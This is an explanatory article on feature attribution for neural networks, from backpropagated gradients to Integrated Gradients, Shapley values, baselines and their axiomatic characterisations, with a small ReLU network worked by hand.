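# Neural networks as composed functions, and how the composition is used to explain predictions

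## The network as a function and as a chain of layers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The network is composed of simpler functions called layers, from a handful to a few hundred. The first layer acts on the input, and each later layer acts on the result of the one before it. A network may predict well even though nobody can say what a given prediction is based on. Feature attribution methods try to explain individual predictions by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it contributed.

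*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) uses medical diagnosis as an example. Medical images contain artefacts unrelated to the disease, and a network trained on too few images may rely on those artefacts. Its accuracy on similar images would not reveal this, but a map of which pixels drove the diagnosis might.

### Two arguments, one of them fixed

A neural network is a function $f_\theta(x)$, where $x is the input and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, all the network's weights and biases. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook on differentiating computer programs, treats a network as a function of both $x$ and $\theta$. Training uses many examples to adjust $\theta$ until the outputs fit the data. Explaining a prediction after training means keeping $\theta$ fixed and finding what in a single input $x$ produced the output.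 An attribution can therefore show that a network relies on an artefact, but not which training images caused it to do so.

Backpropagation is used both to train a network and to explain its predictions. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out that it yields derivatives with respect to all the parameters and all the inputs. Many attribution methods start from the derivatives with respect to the inputs, which training rarely needs.

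Attribution also requires a single number to explain. Samek and colleagues reduce the trained model to a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}$, which maps $d$ input features to one score. In classification, this score measures the evidence for or against a class. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand such scores, and the analyst picks one, which need not be the highest. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) allows the explained class to be the correct label or a different one.

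Language models give analysts more choice about which output to explain. The model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits $u_1,\dots,u_M$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$. Analysts explain either the logit or the probability. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the logit of the next word for its gradient-based methods and the probability for a method that erases parts of the input.

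Attributing a logit and attributing a probability can give different results, because adding the same constant to every logit $u_i$ leaves every softmax probability $p_i$ unchanged. Suppose one word in the prompt raises all the logits by 2. That word should receive a score of 2 when the logit is attributed and 0 when the probability is. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) removes the shared part by explaining the difference between the logit of the wrong token under investigation and that of a plausible alternative. *DeltaTrace* (2026) works with longer stretches of text, using a score that rises with the probability of a chosen span of the response.

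Generative language models complicate attribution further, because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning until the analyst states, among other things, which score they explain, what stays fixed and which features may receive credit. Suppose a model is translating "The dog is black." and has so far written "Le chien est". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", the credit concentrates on the French words, since they help to predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt may receive credit, it concentrates on "black". Across 120 questions from a public dataset, with all earlier tokens eligible, Nguyen found that a model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution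 and the question 25%. These figures apply only to predicting the next token, so they don't measure how much the prompt mattered.

From here on, $y$ is the one chosen number, whichever it is.

### The chain

A feedforward network computes $y$ in steps:

$$a_0 = x,\qquad a_\ell = f_\ell(a_{\ell-1})\ \text{ for } \ell = 1,\dots,L,\qquad y = a_L .$$

In one line, $f_\theta = f_L\circ\cdots\circ f_1$. Each $f_\ell$ is a layer, and the entries of $a_\ell$ are activations, the values that the layer's units take for this particular input. The ordinary layer has the form

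$$f_\ell(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell\, a + b_\ell),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, using weights from the matrix $W_\ell$, and adds its own bias from $b_\ell$. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer often omits the ReLU so that scores can be negative.

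Without the ReLU, adding layers would not expand what the network can represent. The expression $W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$ multiplies out into one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the same happens with a hundred layers. *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), a long review for engineers, gives the classic example of a function that a purely linear network cannot represent, exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Attribution would be simple and largely uncontroversial in a linear network, though, because each input's contribution would be its coefficient times its value.

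In many networks, an activation may feed several later steps, and a step may combine several earlier results. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* describes such a computation as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result, and no loops. A computer can run the steps in any order that puts each step after the ones it depends on. A plain chain is the special case where each result feeds only the next step. Even then, the division into layers is partly a choice, because the same function can be written as a chain in many ways.

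### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$
$$y = 2h_1-h_2+3h_3 .$$

As a chain it has $L=2$ layers, with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2=0,$$

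which makes 13 parameters, counting the zeros.

Computing the layers in order is called the forward pass. At $x=(2,1)$, the three sums are $3$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU turns them into $h=(3,2,0)$, and the output is $y = 6-2+0 = 4$.

The 4 does not split between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in any obvious way. Raising $x_1$ raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which have opposite effects on $y$. The bias of $-1$ inside $h_2$ also affects the output but comes from neither input. The unit $h_3$ has the largest weight but is off at this point, and a different input would switch it on.

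### The gradient, and why one backward pass is enough

Suppose the input moves by a small amount $dx$. The first layer's activations then move by $J_1\,dx$, where the Jacobian $J_1$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The second layer's activations move by $J_2J_1\,dx$, and so on up the chain. This is the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1 ,$$

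with each Jacobian taken at the activations from the forward pass. For a ReLU layer, $J_\ell = D_\ell W_\ell$, where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for every unit whose sum is negative. At a sum of exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and software usually returns the slope from one side, 0 or 1. That does not arise in the example, where the sums are $3$, $2$ and $-1$:

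$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=2\,(1,1)-(2,-1)=(0,3).$$

The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero because the effects of $x_1$ through $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises $h_1$ by 0.1 and $h_2$ by 0.2, so the output changes by $2\times0.1-0.2=0$. The gradient shows only the sum of these effects. It also holds only near this input. Once $x_2$ passes 2, the third unit switches on and the slope in $x_2$ jumps from 3 to 6.

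A computer can multiply the Jacobians in either order. If it starts from the input end, it tracks the effect of one input at a time, so each input needs its own pass. The direction $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,2,0)$ at the hidden layer and $0$ at the output, and the direction $(0,1)$ becomes $(1,-1,0)$ and then $3$. The backward pass starts from the output end instead, with the row $(2,-1,3)$, which holds the derivatives of $y$ with respect to the hidden units. The inactive third unit changes the row to $(2,-1,0)$, and multiplying by $W_1$ gives $(0,3)$, the derivatives for both inputs at once. Where a computation branches, the backward pass adds the derivatives that arrive along the different branches.

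The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the number of multiplications grows in proportion to the number of inputs when working up from the input, and to the number of outputs when working down from the output. Since $y$ is one number, the backward order needs one pass however many inputs there are. VGG-16, an image classifier that Samek and colleagues use in their experiments, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels in total. Nudging the pixels one by one and rerunning the network would take 50,177 runs, even with each pixel treated as a single number.

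By the rough count in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, a forward and a backward pass together take about twice as much work as computing the output alone. The Baur–Strassen theorem of 1983 gives an exact bound for polynomials. The smallest circuit of additions and multiplications that computes a polynomial's whole gradient is at most five times the size of the smallest one that computes the polynomial. The backward pass also needs extra memory because the Jacobians depend on the activations, and the computer has to store every layer's activations until the backward pass has used them.

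### Attribution, baseline and completeness

A gradient measures how fast $y$ would change as each feature changes, whereas an attribution should measure how much of the actual $y$ each feature accounts for. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(A_1,\dots,A_n)$, where $A_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction at $x$, relative to a baseline input $x'$.

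Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A pixel always has some value and cannot be absent from an image, so the analyst has to choose an input that represents absence. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. For text, they suggest setting the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, to zero. *DeltaTrace* instead replaces the embedding of each token it explains with that of the end-of-sequence token and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.

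Completeness is the requirement that the contributions add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i = f(x)-f(x').$$

When the output at the baseline is zero, the contributions add up to the output, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero. In the example network, all three hidden units are off at the baseline $x'=(0,0)$ and $y=0$, so complete attributions for the input $(2,1)$, where $y=4$, sum to 4. If the baseline is changed to $x'=(1,1)$, the hidden units there are $(2,0,0)$ and $y$ is also 4. Complete attributions for the same input then sum to 0, so any positive attributions are cancelled by negative ones.

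Completeness constrains only the total of the attributions. Relative to $(0,0)$, the lists $(1,3)$, $(4,0)$ and $(-10,14)$ are all complete because each sums to 4. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property a sanity check, which seems right. Choosing among the lists requires a further principle, and attribution methods draw it from two sources.

Some explanation methods use only the function from $x$ to $y$, either by running the network on altered inputs or by taking its gradient. Occlusion blanks out parts of the input and records how the score changes. Samek and colleagues note that it works even on a model available only through an online server. Computing the gradient requires more access to the model, but the gradient still depends only on the function. Backpropagation computes it layer by layer, but by the chain rule, any other way of splitting the function into intermediate steps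 gives the same derivatives.

Other methods use the chain of layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for instance, starts with the output score, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats the division until it reaches the inputs. It uses the weights and activations of every layer. A method that works this way may therefore explain two networks differently even if they give the same output for every possible input, whereas a method that uses only the function must explain them identically.

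## Explanations that use only the input-output function

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while an attribution divides the output among the inputs. The two can rank the inputs in opposite orders.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro earns more in the second investment. But if the investor put 100 euros into the first and 5 into the second, the first accounts for 105 euros of the final capital and the second for 50.

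The two also have different units, since a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input and a contribution is in units of output (*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, 2022). In a regression example in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the plain gradient gave features with linear effects a score of about one whatever their values, so it could not show how much they had added to a particular prediction.

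A decomposition of the output into feature contributions needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves this with a constant function. If the output is always 5, no feature affects it, so every contribution should be zero, but without a baseline the contributions would have to add up to 5.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions, and compared its sensitivities and attributions with references computed from the equations themselves. Different families of methods measured different things rather than approximating a single true explanation. The network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best, so good forecasts did not show that it had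 learned the physics.

### Where the methods agree

For a linear function without a constant, $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$, the usual methods all give feature $x_i$ the same share of the output, $w_ix_i$. The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives $w_ix_i$. Setting $x_i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$. If all the features start at zero and are restored one at a time, restoring $x_i$ raises the output by $w_ix_i$ in any order, so the Shapley value, which averages over all orders, is also $w_ix_i$. These shares add up to the output. If the function has a constant, the shares are the same but add up to $f(x)-f(0)$.

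The example network is not linear, and the methods give four different answers for it. The calculations below explain the output $y=4$ at $x=(2,1)$ relative to the baseline $(0,0)$, where $y=0$.

### Gradient times input

This method multiplies each partial derivative by the value of the feature. The gradient at $(2,1)$ is $(0,3)$, so the attributions are $(0\times2,\ 3\times1)=(0,3)$. They add up to 3, which is 1 short of the output. Near this input the network computes

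$$y = 2(x_1+x_2)-(2x_1-x_2-1) = 3x_2+1,$$

and the missing 1 is the constant in this formula. It comes from the bias of $-1$ in $h_2$, which enters $y$ with a weight of $-1$. Constants have no effect on a gradient.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of a feature is the original output minus the output when only that feature is set to its baseline value. Setting $x_1$ to 0 gives $f(0,1)=5$, and setting $x_2$ to 0 gives $f(2,0)=1$. The scores are therefore $4-5=-1$ for $x_1$ and $4-1=3$ for $x_2$.

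Ancona and colleagues show that, with a zero baseline, this score also equals the feature's value times the average slope of the output as that feature alone rises from zero to its value. As $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2 with $x_2$ fixed at 1, the slope is $-1$ over the first half and 0 over the second. The average is $-\tfrac12$, and multiplying by 2 gives $-1$. The negative slope comes from $h_3$, which is on only while $x_1$ is less than $x_2$. The score of $x_1$ therefore depends on a unit that contributes nothing to the actual output, but it still correctly measures the effect of removing $x_1$.

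The two scores add up to 2, while removing both features lowers the output by 4. No pair of numbers could match all three removals, because $-1$ and $3$ do not add up to $4$. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare match the effect of removing every set of features only where the model behaves linearly.

Redundant features cause a similar problem. If $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ and both features equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they account for the whole output. With images, analysts often remove patches instead of single pixels, but the result then depends on patch size. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map of scores concentrated on the photograph's main subject only when the patches were large.

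### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

In the example, the point on the line at time $t$ is $(2t,t)$. The sums inside the three hidden units are $3t$, $3t-1$ and $-t$, so $h_1$ is on all the way, $h_3$ is off all the way, and $h_2$ switches on a third of the way along. The gradient is $(2,2)$ before that point and $(0,3)$ after it. The attributions are

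$$\mathrm{IG}_1=2\left(\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot0\right)=\tfrac43,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=1\left(\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot3\right)=\tfrac83 .$$

Feature $x_1$ now receives credit because it raised the output on the first third of the line, before $h_2$ began to cancel its effect.

The attributions add up to 4, as completeness requires. To prove completeness in general, let $g(t)=f(x'+t(x-x'))$ be the output at time $t$. By the chain rule,

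$$g'(t)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big).$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, and integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1)-g(0)=f(x)-f(x')$. For a ReLU network, the argument still holds if the line only crosses kinks, because it applies to each straight piece of $g$ in turn. It can fail if the line runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the partial derivatives do not exist at any point, so the attributions are undefined.

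A computer approximates the integral by averaging over sample points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding points if it is too far from the correct value. For the example network, ten evenly spaced points ending at the input give $(1.2,\ 2.7)$, which adds up to 3.9.

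The method has helped find at least one design fault. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a network that predicts how molecules behave gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. To apply it to a prediction, the analyst starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With $n$ features,

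$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In the example, if $x_1$ changes first, the output moves from 0 to 1 and then to 4, so the changes are $(1,3)$. If $x_2$ changes first, the output moves from 0 to 5 and then to 4, so the changes are $(-1,5)$. The Shapley value is the average, $(0,4)$. The changes in each order add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so their average does too, which makes the Shapley value complete.

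Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe two other definitions of $v$. One averages over many reference inputs, and the other uses the expected prediction given the features in $S$. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent, so two analysts who report Shapley values may be reporting different quantities.

Computing exact values also takes many runs of the network, because the number of sets doubles with every added feature. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and even a single sampled order takes about 10,000 runs. Each run uses a mixture of the input and the baseline. These mixtures can look unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this may cause artefacts. The dimmed images that Integrated Gradients uses may also be unlike the training data.

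### Why the four answers differ

Each of the four methods is linear in the function it explains, so its attributions for $y$ are the sums of its attributions for $2h_1$, $-h_2$ and $3h_3$:

| Term (value at the input) | Gradient times input | Leave-one-out | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2h_1$ (6) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| $-h_2$ (−2) | (−4, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−8/3, 2/3) | (−5/2, 1/2) |
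| $3h_3$ (0) | (0, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (−3/2, 3/2) |
| $y$ (4) | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) | (4/3, 8/3) | (0, 4) |

The methods agree on $2h_1$, which is linear over all the inputs they use. For $-h_2$, gradient times input applies the slope at the input being explained to the whole distance from zero, although the unit is off for part of it, so it distributes $-3$ instead of $-2$. For $3h_3$, the result depends on which inputs the method uses. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both use the point $(0,1)$, where $h_3$ is on, while the other two methods use only inputs where it is off.

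Disagreements like this are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some simple functions make it easier to choose between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline zero, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the product $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both features at 2. The Shapley value again splits the output equally, which they call naive, while Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. One argument for the equal split is that setting either feature to zero removes the entire output.

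### Axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues defended Integrated Gradients by listing properties that attributions should have and arguing that it is the natural method that has them. Besides completeness, they asked for linearity, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. A feature that never affects the function should receive zero attribution (the dummy property), and two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. The last property, symmetry, requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values and equal baselines.

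Their argument relied on path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy all these properties except symmetry, and that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can also satisfy all the properties. Later work found gaps in both uniqueness claims.

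The first claim relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that in Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. The theorem therefore does not carry over to networks, and paths that double back are a counterexample.

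For $f=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, one possible path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, then to $(2,1)$, then back to $(1,1)$. The first leg contributes nothing because $x_2=0$. The second adds 2 to the attribution for $x_2$, and the third adds $-1$ to the attribution for $x_1$. The attributions $(-1,2)$ sum to 1, the change in $f$, and the method satisfies the other properties in the first claim. But $x_1$ receives a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Neither a path without backtracking nor an average of such paths can produce that negative score.

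Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding a requirement called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones, no attribution may be negative. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this along with completeness, linearity and the dummy property are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The result extends to ReLU networks when the attribution exists and the paths do not run along kinks. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this class.

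The second claim failed because symmetry restricts a method only when the two features have equal values and equal baselines. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount, Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that a method can satisfy symmetry by following the straight line in those cases and another path in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also require that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions. Under this added requirement, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies symmetry among those that use a single path without backtracking.

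Another characterization of Integrated Gradients assumes no path and replaces symmetry with proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's share relative to a baseline of zero should be proportional to its value. For example, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3)$ outputs 1 at the input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$, while the Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ because neither feature can turn the unit on alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that one attribution method is best for every purpose. The uniqueness theorems are now sound, but how persuasive each one is depends on how reasonable it is to require the property that singles out its method.

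### Dependence on the baseline and the path

An analyst who accepts the axioms still has to choose a baseline. Relative to $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns the example input the attributions $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$. Relative to $(1,1)$ it assigns $(0,0)$, and relative to $(0,1)$ it assigns $(-1,0)$. All three attributions are complete. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which assigns credit to routes through a network, treats the baseline as determining which question the result answers. For example, with another image as the baseline, the result explains the difference between the two images.

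Integrated Gradients always assigns zero to a feature that equals its baseline value. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that, with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird receive zero attribution even if the network uses them to recognise the bird. One remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. Another, Expected Gradients, averages over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this makes explanations more stable and less dependent on any single baseline. Averaging also changes the quantity being explained, because the attributions then add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the baselines.

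The same happens when the baselines lie on the straight line. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that averaging over such baselines is equivalent to a single integral that gives more weight to the part of the line near the input. With baselines spread evenly along the line, the example attributions become $(\tfrac29,\tfrac{13}9)$. They add up to $\tfrac53$, the difference between the output at the input, $4$, and the average output along the line, $\tfrac73$.

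The attributions also depend on the path. The two orders used for the Shapley value correspond to paths along the edges of a rectangle, and they give $(1,3)$ and $(-1,5)$ for the same baseline. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists several alternatives to the straight line, including paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image and paths that avoid regions with large gradients. All of these preserve completeness.

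### How far complete attributions can stray from gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau ask what the axioms imply for any method that satisfies them. Suppose an attribution method $\phi$ is linear, complete relative to a baseline $x'$, and sensitive, which here means that it has the dummy property. For every twice continuously differentiable function $f$ and every point $x_0$,

$$\phi(x,f)=\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+\phi(x,R_{x_0}).$$

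The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $R_{x_0}$ is what remains of $f$ after subtracting its linear approximation around $x_0$. If $x_0$ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is gradient times input.

The proof splits $f$ into a constant, a linear part and a remainder. By linearity, the attributions for the three parts add up to the attribution for $f$. The constant depends on no feature, so every feature receives zero for it. Each linear term $w_jx_j$ depends only on $x_j$, so the other features receive zero and, by completeness, $x_j$ receives $w_j(x_j-x_j')$. This leaves only the attribution for the remainder to be determined.

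The split needs only a gradient at $x_0$, so it also works in the example. The linear approximation at the input is $3x_2+1$, which accounts for the attributions $(0,3)$. The remainder contributes $(\tfrac43,-\tfrac13)$ under Integrated Gradients and $(0,1)$ under the Shapley value. The entries of each pair sum to 1, the amount missing from gradient times input. The identity alone does not limit the size of the individual entries.

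A second theorem does set a limit. It assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that a small change in the function's values can change the attributions only slightly. More precisely, the change in the attributions is at most $L_x$ times the largest difference between the two functions. Then

$$\lVert\phi(x,R_{x_0})\rVert_2\le \frac{L_x\,d}{2}\,M,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear function $M=0$, so every method covered by the theorem reduces to the gradient times the change from the baseline.

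This limit is much less useful for ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to them by smoothing the kinks and then shrinking the smoothing to zero. As the smoothing shrinks, the slope changes over a shorter and shorter distance, so $M$ grows without bound.

Integrated Gradients also fails the condition on $\phi$. The function $\sin(nx_1)\cos(nx_2)/n$ is at most $1/n$ in absolute value, yet for large $n$ its Integrated Gradients at $(1,1)$ with baseline zero are close to $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. So the limit does not apply to Integrated Gradients, although the identity does. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline meets the condition because it uses only the function's values.

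Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive and keep only linearity. They start from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. The analyst decides how to attribute these functions, and the attribution of a continuous function follows by adding up many small boxes. Under one choice, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly. Every feature of a constant function then receives the constant as its score, which violates the dummy property.

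### Saturation and shattered gradients

Gradients can explain a prediction poorly because they describe the function only very near one point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem, called saturation, with the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns 0 to the only feature, although the output is 1. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and assigns the feature $2\times\tfrac12=1$. This satisfies completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, here $x=0$. Also requiring zero attribution for any feature with no effect near the input would contradict completeness in this example, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the two requirements are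 incompatible in general.

Composing layers causes a second problem, because each layer can fold the function again. Consider the layer

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it twice gives two peaks and four straight pieces. After ten applications there are 1,024 pieces, with slopes of $1024$ and $-1024$ in alternation. The output still lies between 0 and 1, but at $x=0.3$ gradient times input is about 307 in size, and moving the input by a thousandth reverses its sign. Integrated Gradients gives the correct total in theory, but the line from 0 to 0.3 crosses about 300 pieces, so the computer would need many sample points to approximate it.

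Trained networks show a milder form of this effect, known as shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell and tracked the score for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did. They note that, in the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient of a ReLU network grows exponentially with depth.

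Averaging gradients reduces the noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, though the result still measures sensitivity and does not decompose the prediction. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line, but its maps are still often noisy, and Lundstrom and colleagues report that researchers generally attribute this to shattered gradients.

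One could instead explain the prediction with a single linear approximation at a reference point, a nearby input for which the network's output is zero. Samek and colleagues give two reasons why this is difficult in a deep network. Some units respond to only a few inputs and others to many, so the prediction mixes local and global effects that one linear approximation cannot capture. The search for a reference point may also end at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original but produces a very different output. A person could not then recognise the reason for the prediction in the difference between the two images.

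These difficulties are the main argument for methods that use a network's layers, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. The whole function may have thousands of folds, but dividing one unit's value among its inputs is a much smaller problem than dividing the network's output among thousands of pixels.

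## Rewriting the network as a linear map at one input

For a given input, some ReLU units are on and the rest are off. With that pattern fixed, each layer is linear, so the layers multiply out into one linear formula.

The diagonal matrices $D_\ell$ from the gradient record the pattern. At this input, applying ReLU to a layer's sums gives the same result as multiplying them by $D_\ell$. For a network with two hidden layers,

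$$y = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,x + \big(W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3\big).$$

The product in front of $x$ is the gradient. The term in brackets is a constant, in which each bias is multiplied by the masked weights between it and the output.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two hidden layers of three units and no biases. Suppose the first two units in each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer then outputs $(x_1,x_2,0)$, the second outputs $(x_2-x_1,\,x_2,\,0)$, and the output layer subtracts the second entry from the first, which leaves $-x_1$. The same formula holds for every input that produces this on/off pattern, namely every input with $x_1>0$ and $x_2>x_1$.

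For the example network at $(2,1)$, the masked matrices give the same local formula as before:

$$W_2D_1W_1=(0,3),\qquad W_2D_1b_1+b_2=1,\qquad y=3x_2+1 .$$

This formula holds wherever $x_1+x_2>0$, $2x_1-x_2>1$ and $x_2<x_1$. The feature $x_1$ is absent because its effects through $h_1$ and $h_2$ cancel. We cannot tell from the formula alone whether the network ignores a feature or the feature's effects cancel.

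### What to do with the constant

Gradient times input leaves out the constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, assign the constant to the biases. They prove that for any ReLU network

$$f(x;b)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b ,$$

where $b$ lists all the biases. In the example, the derivatives of $y$ with respect to the three hidden biases are $(2,-1,0)$, which the backward pass computes on its way to the inputs. Multiplying them by the biases $(0,-1,0)$ gives $(0,1,0)$. The full list of shares is therefore 0 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 1 for the bias of $h_2$.

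Sarpong and Commey point out that these shares add up to the output, not to its difference from the output at a baseline. The two totals agree in the example because $f(0,0)=0$. If the output layer had a bias of 10, the shares would add up to 14, while the Integrated Gradients attributions relative to $(0,0)$ would still add up to 4.

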